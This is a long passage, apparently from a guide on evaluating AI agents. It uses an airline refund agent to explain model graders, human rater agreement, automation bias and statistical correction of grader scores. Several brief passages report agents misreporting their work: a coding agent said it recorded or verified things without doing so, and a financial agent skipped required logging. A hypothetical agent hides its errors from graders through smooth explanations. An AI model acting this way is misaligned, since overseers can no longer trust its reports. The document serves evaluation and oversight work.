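Using the graders in Anthropic's order of preference, with code first and people last, saves money because most runs never reach a person. But an early mistake may never be corrected. If the airline discards every run that fails the database check, nobody will discover if the answer key was wrong. People should therefore read some of the runs that the code failed, as well as those that were difficult for the model to grade.

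Another option is to let a model grade everything and send only its uncertain verdicts to people. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers in 1,850 pairs, the service changed its verdict on 95. It had been at least 90% confident in only three of those, so a 90% threshold would have sent the other 92 to people. But on prose with no reference answer, every model grader they tested was confident even though its accuracy was close to chance.

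Im's results show that escalation can fail badly when a grader is consistently wrong. Suppose the airline has the model grade each run twice and sends the run to a person if the verdicts differ. On Im's data, only about 2% of runs would reach a person, and they would include one of the 11 forbidden changes. The airline would do better to also escalate based on the stakes, for example by having a clerk check every large refund, however confident the model is.

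Several graders can also judge the same run in parallel. This helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with a standard formula:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

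Here k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same quality would almost never have been wrong.

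*SLR-Eval* (2026) found a similarly small benefit on software specifications, though the task was much simpler than grading an agent. Taking the majority of nine model verdicts raised agreement with each of two human reviewers by only about one percentage point. The airline would probably gain more by pairing a model with code, since they work from different evidence. When the model passes a run that the database check fails, a person can look into that specific disagreement.

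### Experts who write the criteria and read no runs

A more radical proposal, *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026), has experts write the difficult scenarios, scoring guidelines and audit rules before testing starts. Software then applies them to every new version of the agent, with models acting as customers and graders. Experts don't read each run, although the cost model allows for them to review flagged ones.

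The attraction is that expert work becomes reusable. Let C be the cost of writing the material, H the cost of having a person read one run, and E the cost of testing it automatically. If a share r of runs is flagged and each flagged run costs R to review, the arrangement becomes cheaper than reading everything after N runs:

N = C / (H − E − rR)

Suppose the airline spends $5,400 on writing automated tests. Having a person read a run costs $20, and testing it automatically costs $1. People still review 5% of runs at $20 each, which adds an average of $1 per run. The airline breaks even after 5,400 / (20 − 1 − 1) = 300 runs, and each further run saves $18.

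Bousetouane tested the approach on agents for coding, financial advice and medical triage. The study covered 47 combinations of subject, agent and grading model, with ten 50-turn runs of each, or 23,500 turns in total. Some of the findings are convincing because anyone can check them against the log. On eight of 50 turns, a coding agent said that it had recorded or updated something, or would verify it, but didn't make the tool call. A financial agent was required to log its substantive discussions but did so only ten times, although 40 turns called for it.

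The model graders' scores are much weaker evidence. The median score for task success was 8.27 out of 10 with the smallest grading model and 5.00 with the largest. Bousetouane takes this to mean that larger models are stricter, which is plausible, but nobody has compared the scores with experts' scores. Bousetouane also acknowledges that the study did not test how much the expert-written material contributed by removing it. The study also did not have experts read the same runs. It therefore shows that prepared checks can find certain failures repeatedly, but not that experts can stop reading runs. The companion paper, *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026), says that experts should help validate sensitive cases.

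The main argument for continued reading is that experts can write checks only for failures they have thought of. *RubricCraft* (2026) notes that a rubric can look complete until someone applies it to real attempts. Its software compares several attempts at a task, looks for differences the rubric does not capture, and adds or repairs criteria.

Reading transcripts also exposes faults in the software around the agent. Anthropic's guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a research benchmark. A researcher then found several problems, including a grader that expected 96.124991… and so rejected 96.12. After Anthropic fixed the problems and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Im found a similar fault while testing safeguards in which a model checked each database change before the agent could make it. The safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden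 changes. In one shop run, the checking model kept rejecting a legitimate request because it received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status came at character 950.

Continued reading need not cost much. In the airline's example, reading a random 5% of the first 300 runs would add 15 transcripts, or $300, to the $5,400 it had already spent on writing criteria. Bousetouane's formula compares prepared criteria with reading every run, but the airline can combine the two. Its clerks can write the criteria first and then read a sample of runs, chosen by a rule the airline sets in advance.

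### When AI designs the evaluation

If experts' time is the bottleneck, an AI model might also write the criteria. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested this at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*. They gave a coding assistant, Claude Code, the source code and transcripts of 20 agents and asked it to design and program an evaluation for each. They made each request twice, once in general terms and once in specific terms, for 40 evaluations in all.

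When the assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and planned before it programmed, only 30% of its evaluations both ran and produced meaningful results the first time. It also used too many metrics, averaging 12 per agent, and many measured things like speed and text length. Some plans were sensible, but the code didn't follow them. One plan called for expert review on a five-point scale, but the code checked for keywords. Another evaluation scored travel itineraries by searching for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" earned the same score as a detailed plan for a visit.

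The researchers then built EvalAgent, which gives the same assistant written procedures for evaluation, reusable code and current software documentation. Its success rate was 65%, and three experts preferred its evaluations to the unaided assistant's in 79.5% of comparisons. Nine of its 14 failures had the same programming fault, and the researchers estimate that fixing it would raise the success rate to 87.5%. Current models are also much stronger than Sonnet 4.5, so getting the code to run is unlikely to remain the main obstacle.

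Choosing the right things to measure may be harder. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether EvalAgent's evaluations reach correct verdicts about the agents. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) comes closer. It took AI-written criteria that a response had failed, changed the response to meet one of them, and checked whether any result on an expert's rubric changed. For 82% to 87% of these criteria, none did. A developer who worked through the AI's list of faults would mostly be fixing things the expert hadn't asked for.

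Microsoft (2026) warns software developers of the opposite mistake, in which a model that doesn't know a technology writes plausible criteria that pass incorrect code. The airline could reasonably ask a model to draft criteria from its refund policy, provided a clerk corrects them. It should do this before the model reads any runs, because *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* found that a model that writes and applies a rubric in one step tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did.

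### Combining the verdicts

The airline needs a rule for combining the graders' answers into one result. It can require every check to pass, add up weighted scores, or make the overall result a fail whenever certain checks fail.

A weighted score can pass a run that lacked consent, as the earlier points example showed. The table compares that fault with a curt tone under each rule. Each run has one fault. The five criteria (amount, identity, consent, accuracy and tone) have equal weights, and the pass mark is 70%.

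| Rule | No consent | Curt tone |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Fail | Fail |
| Weighted average | 80%, pass | 80%, pass |
| Veto for everything except tone | Fail | Pass, with a lower quality score |

*KWBench* (2026), a test of professional knowledge work, uses a veto rule in which a run that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Any other run scores 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i, where g is the share of "good-to-have" criteria it meets and i is the share of "ideal" ones. The reasoning is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it is written.

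Sharma and colleagues use a softer version. Their tool takes a weighted average of all the scores and caps it at the lowest score on any critical check. An agent that gets 0.3 on a critical check and does well on everything else therefore ends up with 0.3.

The rule also has to cover cases where code and a model give different verdicts on the same criterion. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, failing certain code checks is enough to fail a criterion, but a criterion that passes them can still fail on other grounds. This suits the airline's refund amounts, because a wrong payment should fail however well the agent explains it. It would be a poor rule for a crude check such as a search for the words "business days", which an agent could fail by writing "about a week, not counting weekends".

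Requiring every check to pass has a less obvious cost, because each check sometimes fails a good run. Suppose a run must pass three checks, each of which wrongly fails 5% of good runs, and their mistakes are independent. The share of good runs rejected is:

1 − 0.95³ = 1 − 0.857 ≈ 14%

With ten such checks, it would be 40%. It is lower if the checks tend to make mistakes on the same runs. For three checks, it can range from 5%, if their mistakes always coincide, to 15%, if they never do.

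Repeated runs make this worse. If the airline counts a task as a success only when all three runs pass, and the graders' mistakes are also independent from run to run, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 0.857³, or 63%, of its tasks. The airline could easily conclude that the agent is unreliable.

Dropping a check would reduce these false fails, but it would also let through the violations that only that check can catch. A clerk could instead review the runs that failed exactly one check, which account for 13.5 of the 14.3 percentage points of false fails in the three-check example. If the clerk always judged these runs correctly, the airline would wrongly reject fewer than 1% of good runs. The clerk would also have to read the bad runs that failed only one check, so the workload depends on how often the agent really goes wrong.

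## Organising the people who grade

Unlike the clerk in that last calculation, who never made a mistake, real clerks overlook messages, read the same rule differently and sometimes disagree about how an airline should treat people. If only one person grades each run, the airline won't find out how often this happens.

### The procedure in order

For the refund agent, the work could go like this:

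1. Choose graders who know the subject, such as refunds clerks for consent and eligibility.
2. Write the rubric, and give each criterion an example that passes, one that fails and one that only just passes.
3. Have all the graders score the same 20 practice runs, compare their reasons and fix any wording that caused trouble.
4. Remove names and other signs of who or what handled the conversation.
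5. Have two people grade each run separately, without seeing each other's verdicts or the model grader's.
6. Measure how often they agree on each criterion.
7. Settle the disagreements, revise the rubric where it was at fault, and regrade every run that the revision affects.

The right expertise may be narrower than a job title suggests. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics. The researchers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them, so they relied on the specialist who contributed each problem for its solution. At the airline, a clerk who handles cancellations every day may know little about group bookings. A short entrance test on runs with settled verdicts would reveal this, but the airline shouldn't set the pass mark too high. If the person who wrote the rubric also settled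 those verdicts, a strict test selects people who think like the rubric's author, and their later agreement will look better than it should.

Agreement on the practice runs proves little either, because the graders have already discussed them. The airline should measure it on new runs.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, followed many of these steps on a harder subject. They want to make AI better at reasoning about fields such as ethics and decision theory, where there is no answer key, so they collected expert ratings to score models against. Six people rated 951 critiques of written positions. The rubric has seven items scored from 0 to 1, including how central the attacked issue is, how well the attack succeeds and how good the critique is overall.

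AI models wrote about half of the critiques. The team showed raters the source at first but soon hid it, since it could sway the scores. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that raters could often still tell when a model had written a critique. Because the models' critiques tended to be weak, a rater who recognised the style could make a fair guess at the score. The airline would have the same problem if its clerks make typing errors and its agent doesn't. After the grading, it could ask the graders to guess which conversations the agent handled. If they guess much better than chance, the airline should be more cautious about any gap between the agent's scores and the staff's.

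### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

People tend to lean toward a suggestion they have already seen, which psychologists call automation bias when the suggestion comes from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Even the most experienced radiologists were affected, choosing the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The effect may be larger or smaller for people grading refund transcripts.

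A model grader also gives reasons, which can make a wrong verdict more persuasive. One position in Cooper and colleagues' dataset claims to derive a moral obligation from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, presumably because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The argument's weakness is its second premise, and a critique that attacked it scored between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, with a fluent explanation of how it exposed a well-known fallacy. A tired rater who read that explanation before scoring might well have agreed.

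Emery Cooper, who did most of the rating, compared her scores with those of the strongest models and rechecked the biggest differences. A person can catch slips this way without starting from the models' scores. But this check misses any mistake that she and the models share. It also tends to move her ratings toward the models' ratings, which makes the models look better than they are if the same ratings later serve as the standard.

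The same bias may have affected Cao and colleagues when they checked a model's flags on airline runs, because they knew the model had flagged every run they read. They could have tested for this by mixing in some unflagged runs without marking which were which.

### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of runs on which two graders give the same verdict. It can look high when nearly every run passes. Suppose two clerks each grade the same 100 runs for consent:

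| | Second clerk passes | Second clerk fails |
|---|---|---|
| First clerk passes | 84 | 6 |
| First clerk fails | 6 | 4 |

The two clerks agree on 88 of the 100 runs. But each clerk marked ten runs as failures, and only four of these were the same. The 88% figure is misleading if the airline cares mostly about catching missing consent.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept the same overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random:

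κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here each clerk passes 90% of runs. By chance, both would pass a run 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common failures are. If each clerk had passed half of the runs and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that graders are careless, and the airline can't fairly compare kappas from two sets of runs with very different failure rates. It should report the four counts alongside kappa.

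Cohen's kappa works for two graders who sort the same runs into categories. *Krippendorff's alpha* is needed when there are more graders, when they grade different subsets of the runs, or when they give scores and a small difference should count for less than a large one. Other versions of kappa handle some of these cases, but alpha handles all of them. Its formula is:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

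Alpha would be the right measure for Cooper and colleagues' dataset on all three grounds. Six people scored critiques from 0 to 1. Cooper rated 946, and the others rated between 25 and 211 each.

Agreement between raters can't be measured where only one person has given a rating. The 951 critiques have 1,458 ratings, so at least 444 critiques must have a single rater. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a later version with 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings, in which at least 782 arguments must have just one. Epoch AI reports how well each model's ratings correlate with the average of the experts' ratings, but for more than half of the arguments that average is a single expert's rating.

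Having one person do most of the grading is a sensible way to save effort if that person is reliable. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an announcement of an early release, says that three other people each rated more than 100 of the same items to validate Cooper's ratings. The airline could similarly have one clerk grade every run and a second clerk grade a random quarter. If they agree well on that quarter, the airline can rely on the first clerk's grades for the rest, although it won't catch her individual mistakes there.

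### Finding out why graders disagree

The airline needs to know why two graders disagree before it can fix the problem, so each grader should note the message or database record behind a verdict. The two clerks can then compare notes. If they still disagree, a third clerk can decide, preferably after reading the run but before hearing either side. Otherwise a junior clerk may defer to a supervisor.

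Sometimes the cause is carelessness. A clerk who overlooked the customer's "yes" will usually change the verdict when somebody points to the message. The airline can also check for carelessness by giving a clerk a few of the same runs again several days later and comparing the verdicts. The remedy is to correct the verdict and look at the clerk's workload, training or screen layout, because rewriting the rubric would make it longer without preventing these mistakes.

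In other cases the rubric is vague. One critique in Cooper and colleagues' dataset attacks approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Two raters scored it quite differently on two of the criteria:

| | Strength | Centrality | Strength × centrality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Second rater | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

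The graders agreed about how much damage the critique did, but disagreed about how much of it to attribute to strength and how much to centrality. Cooper and colleagues found the boundary between the two criteria ambiguous, so they advise using only the product of the two scores. An airline with a similar problem could merge its two criteria or define the boundary between them more clearly.

Graders can also agree on what happened and what the policy says, but disagree about what the agent should have done. Suppose a customer asks to cancel an uninsured economy ticket three days after booking because she has lost her job. The agent refuses politely, as the policy requires. One grader passes the run because he thinks the airline should treat everyone alike. Another fails it because she thinks a decent agent would have referred the case to a supervisor. More training won't resolve this disagreement,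 but the product owner can decide which behaviour the airline wants and add it to the policy.

Nobody at the airline can settle some of these differences. If customers disagree about whether a reply was warm or overfamiliar, there may be no correct answer, and a majority vote hides the disagreement. Suppose ten customers rate 100 replies, and the same four find every reply too familiar. All 100 replies pass by majority vote, even though 40% of the customers disliked every one. A majority vote is a reasonable summary when the dissenting votes are scattered among graders and look like mistakes. When the same people keep dissenting for the same reason, the airline should report the split and find out whether they have something in common, such as reading the replies in a second language.

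In Cooper and colleagues' procedure, raters whose scores differ widely discuss the critique. A rater who had overlooked a point may add a new rating with a comment explaining the change, but the original stays in the dataset. The airline should also keep the original ratings and calculate agreement from them, because graders' verdicts are no longer independent after they have talked.

### METR's tasks without an automatic score

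Some work can't be checked against a database or a policy, so experts score it using their own judgement. METR tested models on such tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Two of the tasks appear in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

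In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models were much stronger on coding, where a program can check the answer, though they are also improving on the hard-to-score tasks.

A score of zero is worse if the staff read more designs. If one design in ten were useful, a batch of ten would contain no useful ones about 35% of the time, but a batch of 30 only about 4% of the time. How bad the score is also depends on how many human designs the same staff would call useful, since maintainers in METR's earlier study accepted only 68% of the human-written code. Usefulness to METR is also a demanding standard, because a competent design may duplicate something its researchers already have.

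Both METR's result and Cooper and colleagues' experiments suggest that skill at checkable work carries over poorly to judgement. Cooper and colleagues compared models' rankings of critiques of the same position with Cooper's own. A model lost points for each pair it put in the wrong order, and lost more when Cooper had rated the two critiques far apart. GPT-5, the best of the models they tested in 2025, had an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers' best guess is that this is because companies train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify. Newer models may do better, but developers still find it harder to reward good judgement automatically than correct code.

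Such tasks are expensive because they need expert time. Cooper and colleagues' raters took about 5 to 15 minutes for a short position and critique, so their 1,458 ratings would have taken about 120 to 365 hours. Longer texts take longer, and judging a proposed evaluation probably takes longer still, because the reviewer has to work out whether the tasks are possible and what a high score would mean. A team that plans to grade this way should budget for a second reader from the start, since one expert's view of what is useful may be quite personal.

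### When the expert is wrong

Experts also make mistakes on questions that do have a correct answer. For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for research problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They asked for numerical answers because a model grader might misjudge whether two formulas were equivalent. One problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical type of particle, turn into light. The researchers added specific masses and other values so that code could compare the result with the specialist's.

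OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's Codex software, solved 49 of the 50 problems when it had web access. The first grading had marked several more of its answers wrong. When the researchers examined these answers and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected their solutions, all of these answers proved to be right.

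Some of the problem statements had faults too. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers changed the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen. With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. The researchers admit that its solution involves some play on the terms in the question, and no other agent solved it.

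A team that rechecks only the failures can raise an agent's score but never lower it. This probably matters little for TheoPhysEval, because an agent is unlikely to reach the same wrong number as a specialist by accident. They could still match if both copied a faulty formula, or if the specialist had used AI to work out the solution, as some did. Rechecking only failures is a bigger problem for pass-or-fail judgements, where an agent's wrong answer can match a wrong key far more easily. The airline should therefore recheck a random sample of passes along with the disputed failures.

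Hiding who gave each answer also helps. A specialist who hears that a famous model disagrees may give way too quickly or defend the original answer out of pride. The airline could give the disputed case to a second clerk, who works out the refund from the booking records before seeing either answer. This takes longer in physics, where a second specialist may need several days to reconstruct the calculation. Finding the exact step where a solution went wrong usually settles a dispute in physics, and Chandra and colleagues could rely on this, but disputes about tone rarely have such a step.

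### Judging work that experts could not produce

Even as agents become better than the people grading them, experts can still check many answers they could not have found themselves. One TheoPhysEval problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. One of the original paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used formulas from the paper that hold only in five dimensions. A physicist who knew the paper could probably spot this mistake without repeating the calculation.

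The evaluator can make such checks easier by requiring the agent to submit its code and intermediate results. The grader can then rerun the code, try a simple case with a known answer and look closely at the steps where agents often go wrong. This takes far longer than reading the final answer, so the evaluator has to concentrate on disputed or high-stakes cases.

In mathematics, software can take over most of the checking. Chandra and colleagues mention the "dying percolation conjecture", a problem about random networks that AI agents solved. A version of the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. People don't need to follow the argument to know that it holds, but they do have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match the conjecture mathematicians had in mind, because the program would also accept a correct proof of a different statement.

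Software can't determine whether a question was worth asking. Chandra and colleagues write that agents don't seem to share physicists' taste in problems, and that when asked for new ones, they dwell on details a person might find uninteresting. The researchers base this on their own experience and say they can't quantify it. It fits METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations, but in both cases the experts judged by their own taste, so an agent with better taste could get the same low marks at first. Evaluators could test this by carrying out a few rejected ideas, chosen at random, and seeing whether any prove useful.

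The airline agent's advantage over the clerk grading it is more likely to be memory than insight. The agent can compare a long conversation with every clause of the policy, while the clerk may forget what the customer said 30 messages ago. Software can help by showing each database change with the messages that came before it and the relevant clause. It should not show a suggested verdict until the clerk has recorded one. The form should also let the clerk answer "can't tell", because a clerk who has to guess will tend to pass whichever run sounds most convincing.

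## Checking a model grader against people

After two clerks have graded a run separately and settled their differences, the airline can compare their verdict with the model grader's. With enough of these comparisons, the airline can see which mistakes the grader makes and correct the grader's pass rate for the thousands of runs no clerk will read.

### The procedure

1. Draw runs at random from the same pool that the grader will later score.
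2. Have clerks grade them without seeing the model's verdicts.
3. Split the labelled runs into a tuning part and a test part. With 300 runs, the airline might tune on 100 and test on 200.
4. On the tuning part, read the disagreements, clarify the grader's instructions and add examples.
5. Run the finished grader on the test part and report how often it passes bad runs and how often it fails good ones.
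6. Repeat with new runs when the grader, the agent, the policy or the mix of customers changes.

Some teams skip these steps. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether AI models recommend films and products that exist in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed people the grader's verdict and so biased them toward agreeing with it.

Separate test runs are needed because tuning can cause mistakes that don't show up in the tuning runs. *PromptOps* (2026), a study of keeping graders in agreement with people over time, warns that new instructions can fix known mistakes but cause new ones on cases the grader used to handle well. If the airline edits the grader's instructions after reading its mistakes on the 200 test runs, those runs become tuning data, and the airline needs new runs for an unbiased test.

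### Two hundred refund runs, graded twice

Suppose the 200 test runs come out like this:

| | Clerks pass | Clerks fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Model fails | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model and the clerks agree on 136 + 36 = 172 runs, or 86%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that passed every run without reading it would agree with the clerks on 70%.

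Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is lower than the raw agreement of 86%. The clerks pass 70% of the runs and the model passes 80%, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.63. That counts as "substantial" agreement under a common rule of thumb.

The two error rates are more useful to the airline than either figure:

- The model fails 4 of the 140 good runs, a false-fail rate of about 3%.
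- The model passes 24 of the 60 bad runs, a false-pass rate of 40%. It detects only 60% of the failures.

The airline wants a grader mainly to find bad refunds, and this one misses two in five of them. As in the comparison of two clerks, the overall agreement rate hides this because most runs are good. If the agent handled 95% of refunds correctly, a grader with the same error rates would agree with the clerks on about 95% of runs.

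*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model graders in March and April 2026 and recommends kappa as the headline figure. On one set of paired chatbot answers, graders that matched people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Part of that gap seems to arise because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, whereas the kappa apparently includes them. With chance agreement at one third, the paper's figure, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. This is another reason to report the four counts alongside any kappa.

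The 60% detection rate comes from only 60 bad runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 72%. If the agent failed 5% of the time, a random sample of 200 runs would contain about ten bad ones, and the estimate would be nearly useless. The airline would then need to label extra runs that probably failed, and weight the results to correct for oversampling them.

### Correcting the score

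The airline now has the model grade 2,000 more runs that no clerk reads, and the model passes 80% of them. Since the model passes many bad runs and fails few good ones, the true share of good runs must be lower.

Rogan and Gladen published one way to correct it in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders. Let θ be the share of runs that clerks would pass. The model passes 136/140 = 97.1% of good runs and 40% of bad ones, so its pass rate should be:

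0.80 = 0.971 × θ + 0.40 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives 0.40 / 0.571 = 0.70. The general formula is:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here p is the model's pass rate, *sensitivity* is the share of good runs it passes (0.971) and *specificity* is the share of bad runs it fails (0.60).

*Prediction-powered inference*, a newer method, skips the error rates and subtracts the model's average excess. On the 200 labelled runs, the model passed 80% and the clerks passed 70%, so it was ten points too generous:

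θ = 0.80 − (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.70

The two methods agree here because the model passed 80% of both the labelled and the unlabelled runs. If it had passed 85% of the 2,000, prediction-powered inference would give 75% and Rogan-Gladen about 79%. Rogan-Gladen gives the higher estimate because it corrects for the way a grader that confuses good and bad runs shrinks real differences. If the error rates stay the same, two agents that truly succeed on 70% and 80% of runs will score 80% and 86% with this grader.

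### What the unread runs are worth

The clerks' 200 labels already gave an estimate of 70%, so the 2,000 extra runs can only make it more precise. With the labels alone, the standard error is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

For prediction-powered inference, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula with two sources of error. One is the model's pass rate on the 2,000 runs. The other is the correction, which depends on how much the gap between model and clerk varies from run to run. The gap is +1 on 24 runs, −1 on four and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.10 and its variance is 28/200 − 0.10² = 0.13. The standard error is therefore:

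√(0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000 + 0.13 / 200) = √0.00073 = 0.027, or 2.7 points

The clerks would have to grade about 290 runs (0.21 / 0.00073) to reach 2.7 points with labels alone. At 20 minutes per run, the model grader has saved them roughly 30 hours.

Even with unlimited model-graded runs, the standard error would still be about 2.5 points, the same as from about 320 labelled runs, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction. Improving the grader helps more than adding runs. If it caught 90% of failures, the same 200 labels and 2,000 unread runs would give an estimate as precise as one from about 600 labels.

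Rogan-Gladen does worse here, with a standard error of about 4.1 points. The airline would do better to ignore the 2,000 runs and report the clerks' own 70%. The formula uses the labelled runs only to estimate the error rates and doesn't use the clerks' 70% pass rate on them. It then divides by 0.571, which magnifies every error. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen when both methods' assumptions hold. PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, gives less weight to a weak grader and would reduce the airline's standard error to about 2.5 points.

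| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader's raw score on 2,000 runs | 80% | 0.9 points |
| Clerks' labels on 200 runs | 70% | 3.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 70% | 4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | 2.7 points |
| PPI++ | 70% | 2.5 points |

The raw score looks the most precise but is the only one that is wrong. An airline with a pass mark of 75% would approve the agent based on it. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically graded questions over fewer hand-graded ones, even if quality is somewhat lower. That works for comparing two drafts of an agent's instructions, provided the grader treats both alike, but not for measuring against a pass mark, because grading 20,000 runs would only narrow the interval around 80%.

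### Where the corrections fail

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled runs to be a random sample of the runs being scored. If clerks label only the runs that customers complained about, the grader may overrate those runs by a very different amount than it overrates ordinary refunds. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the share of good runs changes, but only if the grader's two error rates stay the same. Error rates measured on one agent can therefore be reused for a new agent only if the grader has the same error rates on both.

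*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a grader's accuracy can depend on which model it is grading. Fiedler summarises a grader's quality as J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a grader that guesses, 1 for a perfect grader and 0.57 for the airline's. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In the more troublesome of the two subjects he studied, a comparison that used one model's error rates for both gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

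The same thing could easily happen to the airline. Suppose a new version of the agent succeeds on only 65% of refunds, but explains its mistakes so smoothly that the grader catches 40% of them instead of 60%. The grader will pass 84% of its runs. Using the old error rates, Rogan-Gladen corrects that to an estimated success rate of 77%, so the airline replaces an agent that succeeds 70% of the time with a worse one. The airline can avoid this by labelling some of each agent's runs and measuring the grader's error rates separately for each agent. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between agents before sharing any calibration, though this check takes some of the labour that sharing was meant to save.

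Rogan-Gladen can also give impossible answers. The airline's formula assumes that the grader passes 40% of bad runs, so if the grader passed only 35% of all runs, the corrected success rate would be negative. This is most likely when an error rate is estimated from few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate for the film catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used more labels. To estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points, it measured its grader's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. It sets negative results to zero and states its assumption that the error rates are constant across all those pairs.

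That study estimates its uncertainty by redrawing whole papers at random, thousands of times, and recalculating the result each time, because comments on the same paper resemble each other. Several runs of the same task also resemble each other. If the airline's 200 labelled runs are 50 tasks with four runs each, they contain less information than 200 separate tasks, and the 2.7 points would be too small. The airline can account for this by redrawing whole tasks in the same way.

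Both methods estimate how many runs the clerks would pass, so if the clerks share a wrong idea about the policy, the corrected estimate will contain the same error.

### RAND's test of five ways to build a grader

The airline's table would look different with better instructions for the grader, and a team could spend months on improving them. In April 2026, the research organisation RAND published a comparison of five ways to do it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used four sets of material that experts had already scored:

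- HarmBench, in which AI models respond to harmful requests and the grader judges how far they complied
- PERSUADE, a set of school essays, of which they used 235
- BioTAQ, which has 48 AI-written answers to specialised biology questions
- TwistDNA, in which AI agents try to order DNA through a supplier's software

The simplest method gave the model the experts' own rubric in a single request. The others had a model rewrite the rubric, split it into a hierarchy of weighted criteria, checked listed items one at a time, or used software called DSPy to tune the instructions automatically. The researchers tried five models and measured the average distance from the experts' score as a percentage of the scale. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

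| Material | Experts' rubric | Rewritten rubric | Split rubric | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |
| PERSUADE | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| BioTAQ | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| TwistDNA | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

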